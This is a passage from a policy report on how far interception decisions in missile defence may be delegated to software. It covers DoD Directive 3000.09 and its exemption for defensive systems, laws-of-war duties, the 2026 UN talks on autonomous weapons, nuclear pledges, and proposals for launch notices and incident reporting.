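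Facini and Stewart suggest an early agreement in which the United States would limit interceptors in orbit if Russia and China accepted equal restraint on weapons such as Poseidon and on systems that deliver warheads from orbit. Washington could then spend more on sensors and shorter-range defences, which threaten a rival's second strike much less. This would be hard to negotiate because China has so far refused such talks and, as Pimpale points out, a country that expects to win an arms race has little reason to accept limits. But the orbital interceptors have not yet flown, and countries usually give up weapons more easily before they have them.

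## Which rules govern the delegation of interception decisions?

No treaty in force specifically limits how far a country may delegate the decision to fire an interceptor to software. Treaties have limited where countries may put interceptors, as the ABM Treaty did until 2002 and the Seabed Treaty still does for nuclear-armed ones. The general laws of war and each country's own military policy govern delegation.

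### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, the relevant policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also officially defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who puts a Patriot battery in automatic mode for an hour, knowing what is likely to fly past, may well meet the standard. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". An essay in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type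 of autonomous weapon.

It requires the military to test a weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or request further input from the operator.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. Emil Michael, who thinks an autonomous response in space carries little risk, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would help decide whether to develop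 one.

The reviewers must check that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have examined it. Before fielding, they must also see evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Missile defences can often avoid this review because of an exemption. It applies if:

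- operators supervise the system and can stop it;
- the system selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people;
- the purpose is local defence against a time-critical attack, or one large enough to saturate the defence;
- the system protects an installation with personnel, or a platform, such as a ship, with people on board.

The 2012 version of the directive had a similar exemption, but for platforms it covered only onboard defence. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon can be located away from what it protects. It also exempted supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment, whether or not the attack is time-critical. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop armed robots.

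Exempt systems still need legal reviews, testing and trained operators. When a weapon that has passed senior review is upgraded, it needs another review if changes to its algorithms take it outside the original approval. An exempt weapon, however, could switch from written rules to a learned classifier without any senior review, as long as its intended use stayed within the exemption. Testers would have to examine the change, but the three officials would not have to ask whether crews understood the classifier's mistakes.

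The 2023 version still appears to be in force. GlobalSpec, an index of technical standards, listed it as the latest in June 2026. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) was still calling for an update in July. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued guidance in November on the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would already qualify for the exemption if they defend a base under an operator's supervision.

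### The exemption in three cases

A Phalanx gun firing at a cruise missile fits the exemption easily. The gun protects the crewed ship it is mounted on, the target is equipment, and the crew has only seconds to respond but can still switch the gun off.

A Patriot battery guarding an airfield against ballistic missiles also fits the exemption, however crowded the airspace, because none of the conditions concerns friendly or civilian traffic. The exemption does not cover defence against a lone aircraft approaching slowly, which is neither a time-critical attack nor a saturation attack. Commanders need specific approval to use a system outside the exemption. But this limit would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, even if the directive had existed then, because the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a highly time-critical threat. Whether the exemption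 applies can therefore depend on a classification that may be wrong. On land, the exemption covers only "static defense of installations", so it is unclear whether it includes a battery protecting troops in the field, as one near Karbala was doing when Patriot shot down the F/A-18.

An orbital interceptor defending a whole country is much harder to fit within the exemption for local defence, and the better reading is that it needs senior review. Although time is short and the networked clause allows the weapon to be far from what it protects, a country is not an installation, and hitting a rocket over northern China is not local defence in any ordinary sense. During the boost phase, nobody can be sure which installation the missile threatens. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the interceptors protect every American base at once, but that would make the word "local" meaningless. Operators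 must also be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, and a fully automatic system might leave them no time to do so.

The Pentagon could avoid the review by giving the interceptors no autonomous mode. Under the directive, a weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by a person counts as semi-autonomous, and an officer who ordered a defence against one observed raid would probably have chosen such a group. A standing order to hit anything rising from certain launch fields describes a class of targets, so a weapon acting on it would be autonomous. General Guetlein wants an adjustable level of automation, up to "fully automated", and a system with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review unless it meets the exemption.

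### A defensive shot under the laws of war

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main modern treaty on the conduct of hostilities, defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile or aircraft in wartime is therefore legally an attack, and the usual rules on attacks apply. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

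The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack only military objectives. An incoming missile is clearly a military objective, while an airliner on a scheduled flight is not. The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to cancel the attack if they learn that they have the wrong target.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A ship's officer may have only two seconds, but the officer's superiors have had weeks to enter the airliner routes, load the IFF codes and set the classification rules. If software makes the final classification, most of the legal duty of precaution has to be met in these earlier decisions. The duty to cancel an attack continues after the first shot, so it applied during the minutes when the USS Gettysburg's watch officer gave no order to cease fire.

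Falling debris raises the question of proportionality, the rule that a force may not attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. Intercepting a missile heading into a city will usually reduce the harm, even if fragments kill someone. But an interception over a town could increase the harm if the missile was heading into open desert, so Iron Dome's practice of ignoring harmless rockets helps to protect civilians as well as to save interceptors. Proportionality is harder to judge when a missile is aimed at a military base beside a town, because the interception may save soldiers but drop debris on civilians.

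Hitting an intercontinental missile in the boost phase can move the danger to another country. The interceptor may destroy the booster but leave the warhead intact and travelling too slowly to reach its target. Suppose the missile would have reached 7.2 km/s, enough to fly about 10,000 km, and was gaining 80 metres per second every second near the end of its burn. If the interceptor stops the engine five seconds early, the warhead travels at 6.8 km/s and falls roughly 2,000 km short. A warhead heading from North Korea to Chicago would come down in Canada and might still explode. Software that chooses when to fire would have to account for the people living under the shortened path, which adds a calculation when there are only seconds to spare.

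In peacetime the laws of war do not apply, but the Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. No comparable rule specifically covers firing an orbital interceptor at a foreign rocket misidentified as an attack. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional interceptors, so the legality of such a shot would depend on the general rules on the use of force and self-defence.

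When a state's forces shoot down an airliner because software misidentified it, the state remains responsible. After Iran sued over Flight 655, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. Convicting an individual is much harder. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and in some courts recklessness, so an operator who honestly believed what the screen showed would probably not be guilty. A commander who left a battery in automatic mode beside an airliner route, knowing that its IFF equipment was broken, would have a much weaker defence. The person most at fault may instead be an official who approved the software years earlier despite a known defect, but criminal law rarely applies to decisions made so long before the shooting.

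### The UN talks in late 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether the agreement should be binding.

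By then 76 states, including 70 of the 128 parties, supported negotiating from the draft, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks positions for campaigners who want a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea were the five that voted against it, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The first three have some of the world's most capable missile defences.

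The decisive conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, but the conference told the experts only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Once the experts have drafted the text, the parties will decide whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners call the mandate "watered-down".

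The expert group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers most of the systems described here. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Negotiators had argued about the word "lethal" during 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts. A weapon still fits the description if a person set the target's parameters, or if it can be used only to destroy objects. A Patriot in automatic mode would therefore count, and so would Phalanx. The text has no exemption for defensive systems, although it leaves room to exclude some types of weapon later.

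According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained in a later session how the draft treats groups of targets. People planning an attack have chosen the target if they have identified a particular formation, but the system counts as autonomous if they specify only a category and it picks objects within that category. This is close to the American distinction between a raid that an officer has seen and a standing order about launch fields.

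The December draft also recommends limiting how long and where a weapon operates, and how many engagements it can carry out by itself. A ship or battery could meet these limits fairly easily, but an orbital network that watches the world continuously could hardly operate within a "defined perimeter". Another provision would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use.

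In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but negotiators removed it, and the ICRC wants it restored. Missile defences could operate under these rules if they fired only at missiles and military aircraft, though the ban on targeting people might complicate firing at aircraft with people inside.

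### Pledges about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover conventional interceptors, even those aimed at nuclear missiles, so a fully automatic Golden Dome would not break it. The statement is also not a treaty and provides no way to check compliance.

Britain, France and the United States had promised more broadly in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" may matter for missile defence. If the software that chooses targets is also used to warn a president that an attack has begun, a person should have to check that warning, even if the interceptors have already fired.

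The distinction between interception and nuclear use does not apply to Russia's nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, because firing one is both. But Russia was not a party to either statement.

### Whether defensive systems deserve lighter rules

A missile cannot surrender or be wounded, so several of the strongest objections to autonomous weapons do not apply to shooting one down. Delaying an interception can also kill the people the defence is meant to protect. The ICRC accepts that attacks on objects such as missiles carry a "significantly lower risk" of hitting civilians or civilian objects, which is a good reason to treat interceptors differently from weapons that target people.

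The ICRC's reasoning, however, concerns objects whose status changes, such as a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while and then give back. A missile never becomes civilian, but software or a crew can still mistake an airliner for a missile. The best-known false engagements came from defensive systems, and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns killed three airmen by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the American directive lists coding errors, decoys and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. Those risks remain when the intended target is an object.

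Speed is also a weak reason for exempting a system from senior review, because the review takes place before development and before fielding and so does not delay firing. A better reason is that officials already know the older systems well and that a ship's gun can do only local damage. This reason does not apply to a new classifier, and it is weaker for Patriot, whose interceptors can hit aircraft many kilometres away.

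Rules based on what the system might hit by mistake would make more sense. Software could have wide freedom against objects moving faster than any aircraft on a path that only a ballistic missile would follow. It should have less against anything that might be an aircraft, even when the aircraft counts as "materiel". In orbit, speed alone cannot identify a safe target, because a rocket carrying astronauts also flies far faster than any aircraft. A country that intercepts missiles in the boost phase would need strict protection for crewed launches.

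### Launch notices, incident reports and independent tests

Existing agreements give some protection against mistaking a test for an attack. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep observing the 1988 agreement. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary commitment to announce ballistic missile and space launches. China, Iran and North Korea have not joined, although China gave the United States some warning before testing an intercontinental missile in 2024.

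A notice can still fail to reach the right people, as Norway's did in 1995. Operators of an automatic defence would need to enter each notice in the software as a temporary hold on shots at rockets from that launch site. The hold should cover only a rocket that follows the announced path, or an attacker could announce a test and launch an attack instead. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, which could have helped to resolve doubtful cases, but they never opened it.

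Incident reporting is less developed. The UN draft would require states to have internal systems for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. It would not require them to publish anything, and it would leave out near misses and most honest mistakes. Civil aviation offers a better model. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential scheme through which American pilots and controllers report errors that harmed nobody. A similar scheme for air defence crews could collect reports of false tracks, failed IFF replies and shots that an operator stopped in time. Allies could share details of technical faults without revealing where their batteries were. The Pentagon could build on the monitoring that the directive already requires after a system is fielded.

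The United States has an independent test office, the Pentagon's DOT&E. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic operational testing and judges whether the weapons under its oversight meet them. It also approves the test plans for major programs. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to fewer than 50 staff, about half its previous size. The office still lacks the Army's data on Patriot in Ukraine. Congress could restore the staff and give the office a right to combat data, including data on systems exempt from senior review.
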